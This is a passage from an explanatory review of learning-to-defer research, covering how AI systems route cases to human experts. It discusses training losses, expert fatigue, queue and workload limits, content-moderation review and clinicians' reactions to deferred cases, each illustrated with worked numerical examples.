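Several standard training methods do worse as experts are added, even though a good router could always ignore the extra ones. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, tested six methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They paired an image classifier with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts who were largely redundant, meaning that they tended to be right on the same photographs. Five of the methods ended up less accurate than the classifier alone.

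| Training method | Accuracy with 8 experts | Accuracy with 32 experts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | |
| Separate estimates (their own method) | 91.8% | 91.9% | |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | Treats each category as its own yes-or-no question, so the probabilities may not add up to 100% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | Rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert and pushes the other correct ones down |
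| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | Lets errors in the expert estimates disturb the category scores |
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss, extended | 81.5% | 71.2% | Adds a term for every correct expert |
| Linear acceptable-set loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | Doesn't distinguish between good and poor experts within the set that happened to be right |

The extended version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss causes trouble because each correct expert adds another term. If all 32 experts are right about a photograph, it contributes 33 terms to the training, while a photograph they all get wrong contributes only one. Training therefore concentrates on photographs that are easy for the experts and neglects those where the classifier is needed most. The experts also leave little room for the categories. If each expert is right 70% of the time, all ten categories together get only about 4% of the ideal shares. In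 theory, the largest output is still the correct choice, but a real model with limited data has trouble learning it.

The PiCCE method was meant to solve this by counting only one correct expert per case, but it has a different flaw that matters a great deal for failure regions. When two experts are both correct, the method reinforces the one that starts with a slightly higher score, so it keeps choosing that expert and the other falls further behind. In a simulation with one rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases where another expert was also right. Montreuil and colleagues' own method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

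Their method keeps the two jobs apart. The AI learns its categories with the ordinary classification loss. For each expert, a separate output learns to predict one thing, whether that expert will be right. The loss for a case is

L = −log p(y) − (λ/J) · Σⱼ [tⱼ log uⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) log(1 − uⱼ)]

where p(y) is the AI's probability for the true answer, J is the number of experts, uⱼ is the estimated chance that expert j is right, tⱼ is 1 if they were right and 0 if not, and λ sets how much the expert estimates count overall. One expert's success no longer lowers another's score. The router then compares the AI's highest probability with the highest uⱼ. This is close to the older idea of estimating each side separately, and it largely gives up the advantage Mozannar and Sontag were after, since the AI's own loss no longer tells it to leave some cases to the expert.

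The result applies mainly to large groups of weak, similar experts. When Montreuil and colleagues used real people's answers to photographs of the same kind, all six methods scored between 94.6% and 96.2%, compared with about 89% for the classifier alone. The people were much more accurate than the classifier, so even the method that deferred nearly everything did well. The researchers had also fixed most of the image network in advance, which limited the damage a poor training method could do. A clinic with two or three distinct specialists is at less risk than a company that routes questions among dozens of similar language models, but either can check whether its router does better than the AI alone.

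### Correcting or combining the expert's answer

In ordinary deferral the expert's answer is final, and the AI's information about the case is not used. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy this can lose. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases. The AI sees the vital signs, which narrow the four to two. The doctor hears the patient's history, which narrows them to a different pair, and exactly one disease is in both pairs. Alone, each can only guess between two diseases and is right half the time. A router that sends the case to one or the other can do no better, because it has to pick one of the two guesses. A model that receives both the history and the vital signs is right every time.

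The learning to ask method uses two models. A standard model uses only the case, and an enriched model also uses the expert's input, such as an answer, a degree of certainty or a test result. A router sends a case to the expert when the enriched model's expected improvement over the standard model is large enough. If the expert has time for only a tenth of the cases, the threshold is set so that they receive the tenth with the largest expected improvement.

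On real chest X-rays, the task was to say whether the patient was free of four conditions. Learning to ask did no better than deferral when the expert gave only a yes or no, but it was up to about 5% more accurate when the expert gave a probability for each condition. Each probability was the proportion of at least three physicians who had reported the condition, so part of the gain may come from consulting several doctors instead of one. The combined system outperformed both the simulated expert and the AI only when it asked for help on at least 95% of the cases, which would save the doctors almost no time.

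An expert who is wrong in a predictable way can be useful after a correction. *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are three degrees too high on average, and correcting this would leave an average squared error of 1. Uncorrected, their average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, so a router whose own forecast has an error of 4 has no reason to consult the model. Subtracting three degrees reduces the model's error to 1, which makes it worth consulting at any fee below 4 − 1 = 3.

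The router has to learn how to correct an expert's answers while deciding whether to buy them. An expert's early results look poor because the correction is still rough, and if the router stops buying the answers at that point, it never gets the data to improve the correction. The method therefore estimates how much of the past error came from unfinished corrections, and favours experts whose performance is still uncertain. On one simulated and three temperature-based series of forecasts, its total cost, including fees, was 2–7% below that of the best of seven methods that used the answers unchanged. With the same correction, one of two other routers did equally well on three of the four series, so most of the benefit seems to come from the correction rather than from better routing.

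These experts were models and simulated sensors. The method also requires the true outcome after every case, which is easy to get for tomorrow's temperature but not for a mole that nobody removes.

A third possibility is to ask several people and combine their answers. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025), an AI draws up a shortlist of answers, long enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability such as 95%. For each case, the method selects the people whose first answer is on the shortlist and whose record suggests they are probably right, then typically takes a majority vote among them. In simulations with real people's answers, this was more accurate than choosing people at random. But the method needs everyone's first answer before it can select anyone, so it doesn't save much effort. It also assumes that people's errors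 are independent, which is least likely in a failure region where everyone finds the same cases hard.

### Too few examples of the expert's work

All these methods need cases for which both the expert's answer and the truth are known, and such cases are scarcest where routing matters most. Suppose a dermatologist has judged 20 melanomas without pigment and got 18 right. The observed rate is 90%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. With the fee of 0.15 from the clinic example, consulting the dermatologist instead of an AI that is right 60% of the time is worthwhile at 90% but not at 70%. Since fewer than 2% of melanomas lack pigment, a clinic would need to see more than 1,000 melanomas to collect those 20.

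Dvijotham and colleagues had this problem with a far larger dataset. They fitted CoDoC's deferral rule on 12,169 mammograms, but only 243 showed cancer. With so few positive cases, many different cut-offs can perform equally well on the data used for fitting and then differ on new patients. CoDoC smooths the estimated score distributions so that a single pair of cut-offs stands out, and the researchers chose the amount of smoothing using a separate set of cases. Smoothing makes the choice of cut-offs more stable, but it can't make up for a lack of data on some kinds of patients.

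### Experts whose accuracy changes

Most routers treat an expert's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If an AI's specificity were 77% all day, a router designed only to minimize false alarms should send cases to the radiologists in the early morning and leave them with the AI in the late morning. A router that used the radiologists' average specificity would make the same choice in both periods, and it would be wrong in one of them.

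Mou and colleagues designed deferral rules that allow for the expert's accuracy to change during a working session. One version has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session. Another uses a network with a memory, which receives as input whether the expert was right on the last case sent to them. Both did better than a standard router in three tests with simulated experts. On photographs, where the simulated experts tired at the same rate as three real annotators, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. On chest X-rays, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect rose from 0.79 to 0.84. The X-ray gain is probably overstated, because the researchers exaggerated the drift in the experts' accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart. When they replayed the three annotators' actual answers to the photographs, the version with a memory gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8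 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern of the day. Removing all feedback about recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern, for instance when their accuracy suddenly dipped. But a router gets feedback on an expert only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that an employer could use a running record of each person's errors to monitor staff, and they say people should be able to overrule a system that takes over when it classifies them as tired.

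### Knowledge the router cannot see

An expert's accuracy may depend on information the router doesn't have. Suppose a family doctor is right for 95% of the patients they know well and 40% of the rest, while the AI is right for 70% of both groups. If the groups are the same size, the doctor is right 67.5% of the time overall. A router with no data on which patients the doctor knows will therefore leave every case with the AI and get 70% right. Sending the doctor the familiar patients and leaving the rest with the AI would get 82.5% right.

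Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this point. A good router has to distinguish the cases the person handles better from those the system handles better, and the more expertise the person has, the finer that distinction must be. When the person relies on information the system can't observe, some of the router's mistakes are unavoidable, however much data it has. The doctor knows which patients are familiar, so in this example it would help to let the doctor claim cases as well as receive them.

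### No expert who is better

If the AI is at least as accurate as every available expert throughout a failure region, the best router leaves the whole region to the AI. Neither more training data nor another expert with the same weakness will change that. For example, CoDoC couldn't significantly improve the two tuberculosis systems because routing offered too little gain.

Adding a better option to the router's list could lower the total. In the clinic example, the lowest total for a spot without pigment was the specialist's 0.25. A biopsy that settled 98% of cases and cost 0.20 would lower that to 0.22. The router could treat the biopsy like any other expert, but no amount of training on past opinions would have shown that it should be added.

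## What referrals cost when expert time is limited

The deferral rule sends a case to an expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one expert is better than everyone else on every case, the rule sends that person every case. No expert could keep up, so a usable rule has to account for the expert time each referral takes.

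| Cost | How it arises | Does the usual deferral loss count it? |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's time | Each consultation uses time that another case could have had | Only if designers add a fee, which is usually the same for every case |
| Delay to the case | The patient waits for an answer and may get worse | No |
| Delay to other cases | Everyone further back in the queue waits longer | No |
| Repeated work | The expert takes the history and examines the patient again | No |
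| Fatigue | The expert becomes less accurate as cases mount up | No, because it treats the expert's accuracy as fixed |
| Loss of practice | A general practitioner who refers every pink spot gets worse at judging them | No |

Mou and colleagues start with a basic loss, which they later change, that counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. Designers could set the referral fee high enough to cover average delay and repeated work as well. But delay and fatigue depend on how many cases the expert already has, so a fee based on the average can be far too high or far too low, depending on the time of day.

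### The price of a consultation

In the 1,000-case example, a specialist consultation in the failure region prevents 0.30 errors on average, so it is worthwhile only if its total cost is less than 30% of the value of preventing one error. A clinic willing to spend £200 to prevent one error should spend up to £60 on the consultation. On ordinary cases, the specialist and the AI are equally accurate, so a consultation isn't worth paying for.

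The number of consultations available limits the total gain. With 50 instead of 200, the clinic gets 15 extra right answers instead of 60.

| Consultations available | Extra right answers if spread at random | Extra right answers if sent to the failure region first | Value of knowing the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 200 | 12 | 60 | 48 |
| 600 | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

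Knowing where the AI fails is most useful when the clinic has just enough expert consultations to cover the cases where it does. With fewer consultations, the clinic can't act on everything it knows, and with more, it would reach many of the same cases by chance even without that knowledge.

When consultations are scarce, using one on a case means giving up what the next case in line would have gained from it. With 50 available, each pink spot that gets a consultation takes it from another that would have gained just as much. If there are 600, a consultation takes up the specialist's time but displaces nothing useful.

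### Why a fixed fee misleads

Suppose an expert can clear 10 cases an hour, and both the arrival times and the time each case takes are random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(10 − a) hours, where a is the number of arrivals per hour. An extra case also delays the cases behind it, and the total time it adds, including its own, is 10/(10 − a)² hours.

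| Arrivals per hour | Average time to an answer | Total time added by one more case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 40 hours |

The expert averages six minutes per case in every row. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the expert has spare capacity for only half a case an hour, so any backlog takes a long time to clear. At 10 arrivals an hour, the average wait grows without limit.

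Suppose that an hour of waiting does as much harm as 0.01 of an error. The delay from referring one more case then does as much harm as 0.025 of an error at 8 arrivals an hour and 0.40 at 9.5. A router that refers cases only when the gain exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.15 makes mistakes at both rates. At 8 arrivals an hour, it holds back a case that would gain 0.10, although the harm from delay would be only 0.025. At 9.5, it refers a pink spot that gains 0.30 but adds 0.40 in delays, most of which falls on other patients.

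### Content moderation with a queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a deferral rule that takes the queue for human review into account. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

Their system makes three decisions. It keeps or removes each new post immediately, decides whether to add the post to the queue for human review, and chooses a waiting post to review when a reviewer is free. The AI's classification stands until a reviewer reverses it, so a harmful post that the AI has kept continues to do harm while it waits.

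The system admits a post when

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period if the AI's decision stands, and ℓ is the number of periods the post will be visible. Their product is the expected loss from never reviewing the post. Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, so the threshold for admitting a post rises as that queue grows. The weight β is 1/√(K · ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest time any post stays visible. To choose the next post for review, the system multiplies the length of each type's queue by how fast reviewers handle that type, then takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

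Suppose two types of post are both visible for 200 periods, so β is 1/√400, or 1/20. Half the posts of the first type do 0.1 of harm per period and half do 0.1 of good. Whether the AI keeps or removes them, it loses 0.05 per period on average. Ninety percent of the second type do 1 of good per period and 10% do 5 of harm. The AI should keep these posts, at an expected loss of 0.5 per period. The rule admits a post of the second type as long as no more than five are waiting, but admits one of the first type only if none are waiting. A review of the second type saves ten times as much, even though the AI is much less sure about the first.

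Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an ideal one that has the same number of reviewers but no waiting, and call the extra loss per period regret. In one of their examples, a post arrives every period and a review takes two periods on average. If the AI decides everything, the reviewers have nothing to do. If every post goes to review, the queue grows so long that posts are no longer visible when a reviewer reaches them. Under both policies, regret rises in proportion to how long posts stay visible. Under the admission rule, it rises at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay visible 100 times as long, the limit on regret rises only tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed, non-random policy can guarantee slower growth.

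These guarantees assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that each post stays visible for a known length of time. A clinic would have to replace r with the improvement it expects from a specialist who is sometimes wrong.

The AI also learns from reviews, so choosing posts only for the immediate benefit of reviewing them can keep it from learning. In one simulation, 50% of the posts of one type were harmful, compared with 95% of a second type that stayed visible for less time. The first type always had the longer queue, so reviewers never saw a post of the second type, and the AI never learned that most of them were harmful. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type that the AI could not yet classify confidently. A clinic that sends specialists only the cases it already knows to be difficult could likewise miss a new type of case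 where the AI fails.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) applies the idea of a congested queue to language models. There too, the penalty for deferring a case depends on the state of the queue, and the system receives the right answer only after the case reaches the front.

### Dividing work among a team

A limit on each person's workload differs from a limit on total spending. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that a shared budget allows every task to go to one cheap, accurate model, as long as the total cost stays within it. A team of people can't work that way, because an analyst with no time left can't use a colleague's free hour.

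Assigning cases one at a time can waste the time of a team's best experts. Suppose two fraud analysts each have time for one more case. Ana is 95% likely to be right on the first case and 90% on the second, while Ben is 90% likely to be right on the first and 55% on the second. A system that gives each case to the best person still free sends the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an expected 1.50 right answers. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises that to 1.80.

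Alves and colleagues' method makes such swaps across a whole batch, such as a day's alerts. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. A solver then looks for the assignment with the best expected result within everyone's daily limit. Managers can change the limits when someone is away, without retraining anything.

They tested the method on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones. An alert system flagged suspicious applications, and a classifier and nine simulated analysts divided up the alerts. In one scenario, a missed fraud cost 1 and a false alarm 0.057. The costs per 100 alerts were:

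| Who decides | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Nobody (reject every flagged application) | 4.79 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 |
| The team, with alerts assigned at random | 4.0 |
| The team, with each alert going to the best person still free | 3.63 |
| The team, with the whole batch assigned together | 3.40 |

Alves and colleagues report that the cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average. Assigning the whole batch of alerts together was significantly better than assigning them one at a time in five of the six scenarios. The classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, so the experiment tested which alerts should go to each analyst or the classifier, but not how many alerts people should handle.

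Training these systems uses expert time too. A method that needs all nine analysts' opinions on 1,000 past cases needs 9,000 opinions, while Alves and colleagues' method can learn from one opinion per case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes another way to train a router with far fewer expert opinions.

Alves and colleagues also warn that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that person's error rate rises and their performance reviews may suffer. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some cases at random, to compare them fairly and see whether anyone's accuracy has changed.

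### Fatigue

A referral can also make later referrals less useful. Suppose the specialist is right on 90% of failure-region cases among the first 50 cases of the day and 75% after that. Referring an ordinary case early gains nothing, and it may push a failure-region case into the later period, where the specialist's advantage over the AI is 0.15 instead of 0.30. When that happens, the unnecessary referral adds 0.15 expected errors, even if the specialist's time costs nothing.

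Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a router to allow for expert fatigue. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when a typical day has 50. In their simulations, an expert's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls with each case. When one of their example curves is applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases, and falls to about 85% by the 38th and 73% by the 60th.

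The router's inputs are the current case and the number of cases the expert has already handled. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each right answer and a penalty if it sends the expert too many or too few cases overall. On four sets of images, it was generally more accurate than four existing methods at every level of coverage. But the simulated experts were equally accurate on easy and hard images. They also never recovered from fatigue during a session, so the experiments did not measure how much a break would help.

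Mou and colleagues' routers, described in the previous section, assume that an expert's accuracy depends on the time of day or the position in a session, regardless of what the expert has been doing. If accuracy declines with the time of day, holding back cases in the morning wastes the specialist's best hours. But if it declines with the number of cases handled, a clinic should save its specialist for the cases that need one.

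### Learning how many cases to hand over

An organization can also find the right workload by trying different amounts. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had 800 people assign patients to appointment times in a fictional hospital. Each of the 6,400 tasks had 20 patients and 10 times with two places each, and participants aimed to choose times that patients would attend. The algorithm placed the patients it was most confident about and left between 5 and 20 to the participant, who had two minutes to place them and more accurate information than the algorithm.

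To find the best number, the researchers replayed these results through UCB1, a standard learning method. It scores each number by its average result so far plus a bonus of √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often it has tried that number. It then tries the number with the highest score. A number's bonus shrinks each time it is tried, so the method tries every number at first and gradually settles on the best.

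Overall, handing participants 18 of the 20 patients worked best. Participants had better information, so handing them more patients helped until they ran short of time. The best number was 20 for the top 40% of participants, 15 for the middle 20% and 18 for the bottom 40%. The figure for the bottom group depends on how the researchers treated unfinished tasks. It was 18 when they filled the gaps at random, but 10 when they left those patients without appointments.

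The right workload therefore depends on the person and on what happens to work they don't finish. But the method learns only how many cases to hand over. The algorithm chooses which ones based on its own confidence, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues say future systems should also consider which decisions are hard for people.

### Which cases should get the consultations

Suppose a clinic has 50 specialist consultations and four groups of 50 patients who could use them. Suppose also that some errors do more harm than others.

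| Group | AI right | Specialist right | Loss from one error | Errors prevented | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | 50% | 60% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual rashes | 55% | 95% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Large dark moles | 95% | 97% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Spots without pigment | 60% | 90% | 5 | 15 | **75** |

The best choice is to refer the spots without pigment, because the gain in accuracy multiplied by the loss from an error is largest for them. Choosing the AI's least confident cases would send the specialist the blurred photographs, which the specialist can hardly read either. Choosing by gain in accuracy alone would send the rashes, and choosing by stakes alone would send the dark moles, where the AI rarely needs help. If consultations vary in length, the clinic should divide the product by the time each one takes. The spots would drop to second place if they took four times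 as long as the rashes.

Confidence is still a reasonable guide when the expert is about equally good at everything and all errors matter equally, and using it requires no data about the expert. In the X-ray study by Shah and colleagues, it did almost as well as the best method.

Choosing referrals by expected gain requires good estimates of the expert's accuracy. In the two fraud scenarios where false alarms cost least, Alves and colleagues' estimates of when each analyst would be right were worse than guessing. In one of them, their method did no better than assigning alerts at random.

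The clinic also has to decide which cases the expert sees first. Suppose a fifth of the cases in the earlier queue are urgent, and the expert always takes those next after finishing the current case. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, urgent cases get an answer in 13 minutes on average, and the others in almost two and a half hours. The average over all cases is still two hours, so this kind of triage gets urgent patients faster answers but doesn't shorten the queue.

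## How people behave when a case is handed to them or is theirs to pass on

In most tests of deferral, researchers collect people's answers and the AI's answers separately, then calculate how accurate the two would have been together if a router had divided the cases between them. CoDoC's mammogram results were calculated this way. The method assumes that a person who receives a deferred case decides exactly as they would if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on clinicians and found that it doesn't fully hold.

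### Clinicians who learn that the AI has withheld an answer

The 259 clinicians worked in nine US states, and about three quarters of them were physicians. Each judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden and serious breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, so for each case the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

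Every clinician did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two versions of an AI tool. One version showed scores for all three conditions, including wrong ones. The other replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians using this version had to confirm that the message didn't mean the patient was free of the condition before they could continue.

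Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which of the AI's predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135, and about 11% of those 28 were correct. The paper describes this as withholding every wrong prediction, although according to its appendix, only 91% of the other 107 were correct. No real system could choose so well, but the design was meant to measure how people react to a withheld answer, separately from how well a system decides what to withhold.

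The results below are for the 28 conditions on which the AI was nearly always wrong.

| | No AI | AI's answers shown | AI's answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the answers were withheld, clinicians gave unneeded treatment as often as they did without AI. But they missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong answers. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, they missed about 11 more than a simulation based on their unaided decisions predicted. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, leaving a condition untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient doesn't have.

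The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness towards the end of the survey could account for some of the difference between aided and unaided work.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. Or the conditions that still had a score may have come to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. Better wording or training might correct a misunderstanding. If the visible scores are the problem, the tool might have to hide all three scores whenever one is doubtful, which would also hide some useful ones.

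Experience with similar tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI withheld its answer. Among the 78 who had used one, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the reason.

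### What to tell the person who receives the case

In an earlier experiment, telling people that the AI had deferred made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A router had deferred all 80 photographs, and the researchers picked them so that the AI was right on half. With each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer, a note that the AI had deferred, both or neither.

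| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No note about deferral | 58.4% right | about 57% right |
| Note that the AI deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

(The right-hand column is worked out from averages in the paper.)

Bondi and colleagues think the note led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people looked.

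Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to what people thought beforehand. Without seeing the AI's answer, people agreed with it on about 70% of the photographs the AI got right, so a correct answer could change few minds. They agreed with it on only 45% of the photographs the AI got wrong, so a wrong answer could change many more correct opinions.

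A difference between the two tasks may explain why the message helped in one experiment and not the other. The wildlife task had a single yes-or-no question, and participants either saw the AI's answer or didn't. The clinicians saw scores for some conditions but not others, and could have inferred something from a missing score. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would carry over to other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. A clinic that introduces deferral would therefore have to test its message on its own staff.

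### Sending guidance along with the case

Hiding the AI's answer protects the person's independent judgement, but leaves them without help on cases that the router chose because they were hard. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, criticise deferral because experts rely too heavily on the AI when it answers and get no help from it when it defers. They propose that the AI should instead offer written guidance on what to consider, and the expert should make every decision.

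*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) combines the two ideas in a method called guided deferral. A language model classifies reports of spinal scans by whether they describe a narrowing that could press on a nerve. It handles the clear reports itself. When it defers a report, it includes the strongest reason for the diagnosis, the strongest reason against it, a short conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report described a nerve squeezed at the base of the spine but never named the condition, and the model gave a probability of 60%.

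In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists judged the 30 cases the model was least sure about. They answered first, and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then keep or change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

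Shi and colleagues proposed a similar order but did not test it. On a yes-or-no question, guidance that appears only after a disagreement reveals the model's answer, but by then the person has already formed a view. The drawback is that nobody rechecks a case when the person and the model agree on a wrong answer, which could happen often in a failure region where both tend to make the same mistakes.

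The pilot does not show how much of the improvement came from the guidance, because no group had a second look without the written reasons. Participants might have corrected some answers after just hearing that the model disagreed. Strong and colleagues also warn that clinicians would need training about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

### Learning when advice helps

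Another approach is to learn from past decisions which cases people judge better with the AI's advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this selective disclosure. The person always decides, and the software chooses only whether to show the advice. For a case x, the value of showing it is

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the chance that a person gets the case wrong without the advice and r₁ is the chance that they get it wrong with it. If people misjudge 30% of a certain kind of email without advice and 18% with it, the value is 0.12. If advice raises their errors from 10% to 16%, the value is −0.06 and the software should hide it. When there is a limit on how often the advice can appear, the best policy shows it on the cases with the highest values and never on a case where the value is negative.

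Estimating these values requires past cases that some people judged with the advice and others without it. The deferral rules in earlier sections compare the AI's accuracy with the accuracy of a person working alone. Selective disclosure measures what people do with the advice, so it doesn't have to assume that they react to it sensibly.

Giacchetta and colleagues first tried the method on recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent. People judged about 79% of emails correctly without advice and 76% when they saw advice on every email. When advice was limited to 30% of emails, accuracy under the learned policy was about 81%. A rule that showed advice on the emails a model was least sure about never did better than showing none, because advice does not necessarily help with hard emails.

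They then ran two experiments with 545 people in total, each of whom judged 20 emails or 20 blurry photographs. For some participants, the software chose when to show the AI's advice. Others could request it, up to a limit of 6 or 14 items. On the photographs, accuracy was 80% when the software chose and 77% when participants did. On the emails, accuracy did not differ significantly (82% and 83%).

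The participants who judged emails followed 96% of the advice they had requested but only 85% of the advice they had not requested. If they had followed all of the unrequested advice, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. The researchers suggest that people value information more when they have chosen to get it. But people who ask for advice are presumably less sure of their own answer, which would make them more likely to follow the advice anyway.

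### Why people hand over the wrong cases

When users decide whether to pass on a case, they have to judge their own chances of getting it right. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, studied how well people do this. Participants labelled 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
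| People, who can pass any photograph to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI, which passes photographs to people when it is unsure | 87% |

People who could pass photographs to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone, and would have done better by passing on every photograph. When the AI decided which photographs to pass to people, it handed one over whenever its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This brought accuracy close to the 90% that a perfect division of the photographs would have achieved.

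However, nobody in the experiment received a photograph from the AI. Participants labelled all 100 without knowing about any hand-over, and the researchers calculated the 87% afterwards. The figure therefore depends on the same assumption that failed with the clinicians. There would probably still be an advantage if the assumption failed here too. Even if people had been seven points less accurate on every photograph they received, as the clinicians were on withheld conditions, the total would have been at least 80%.

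In a second experiment, researchers studied why people delegated so badly. The 453 participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. When they kept a photograph, they were right 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the time at levels 1 to 4, respectively. The AI averaged 77%, so a sensible rule was to hand over anything rated below 4. Without being told this rule, people handed over only 13% of the photographs. When the researchers explained it, people handed over 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. When the researchers enforced the rule automatically, accuracy reached 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

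Participants handed over more of the photographs they felt unsure about and followed the rule once they knew it, so they were not avoiding the AI. But they judged poorly which photographs were hard for them. On photographs that at least 70% of people could label correctly, their certainty tracked actual difficulty. On harder photographs, both their certainty and their decisions to hand over were almost unrelated to difficulty. In a later experiment, showing participants the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph changed neither how many they handed over nor how accurate they were.

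Users who know where an AI fails can face the same problem. To choose between overriding the AI and passing a case on, they also have to know when they are likely to be wrong themselves. They don't need to know this if someone else is better than both the user and the AI throughout the failure region. In the 1,000-case example, the user can send the specialist every case in the region without knowing which ones they would have got right themselves.

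### Asking for a second opinion

Users can also ask another person for an opinion and still make the decision themselves. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three experiments with 1,280 people in total. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews.

In the first experiment, some participants also saw another crowdworker's opinion on every review. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer. In the second experiment, it made little difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

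Some of these second opinions were poor. In one set, crowdworkers agreed with the AI on only six of the 20 reviews (30%). The AI got five reviews wrong, so the crowdworkers could have been right on at most 11, the six where they agreed with it and those five. A second opinion like that can make people aware that the AI might be wrong, but they can't rely on it for the right answer.

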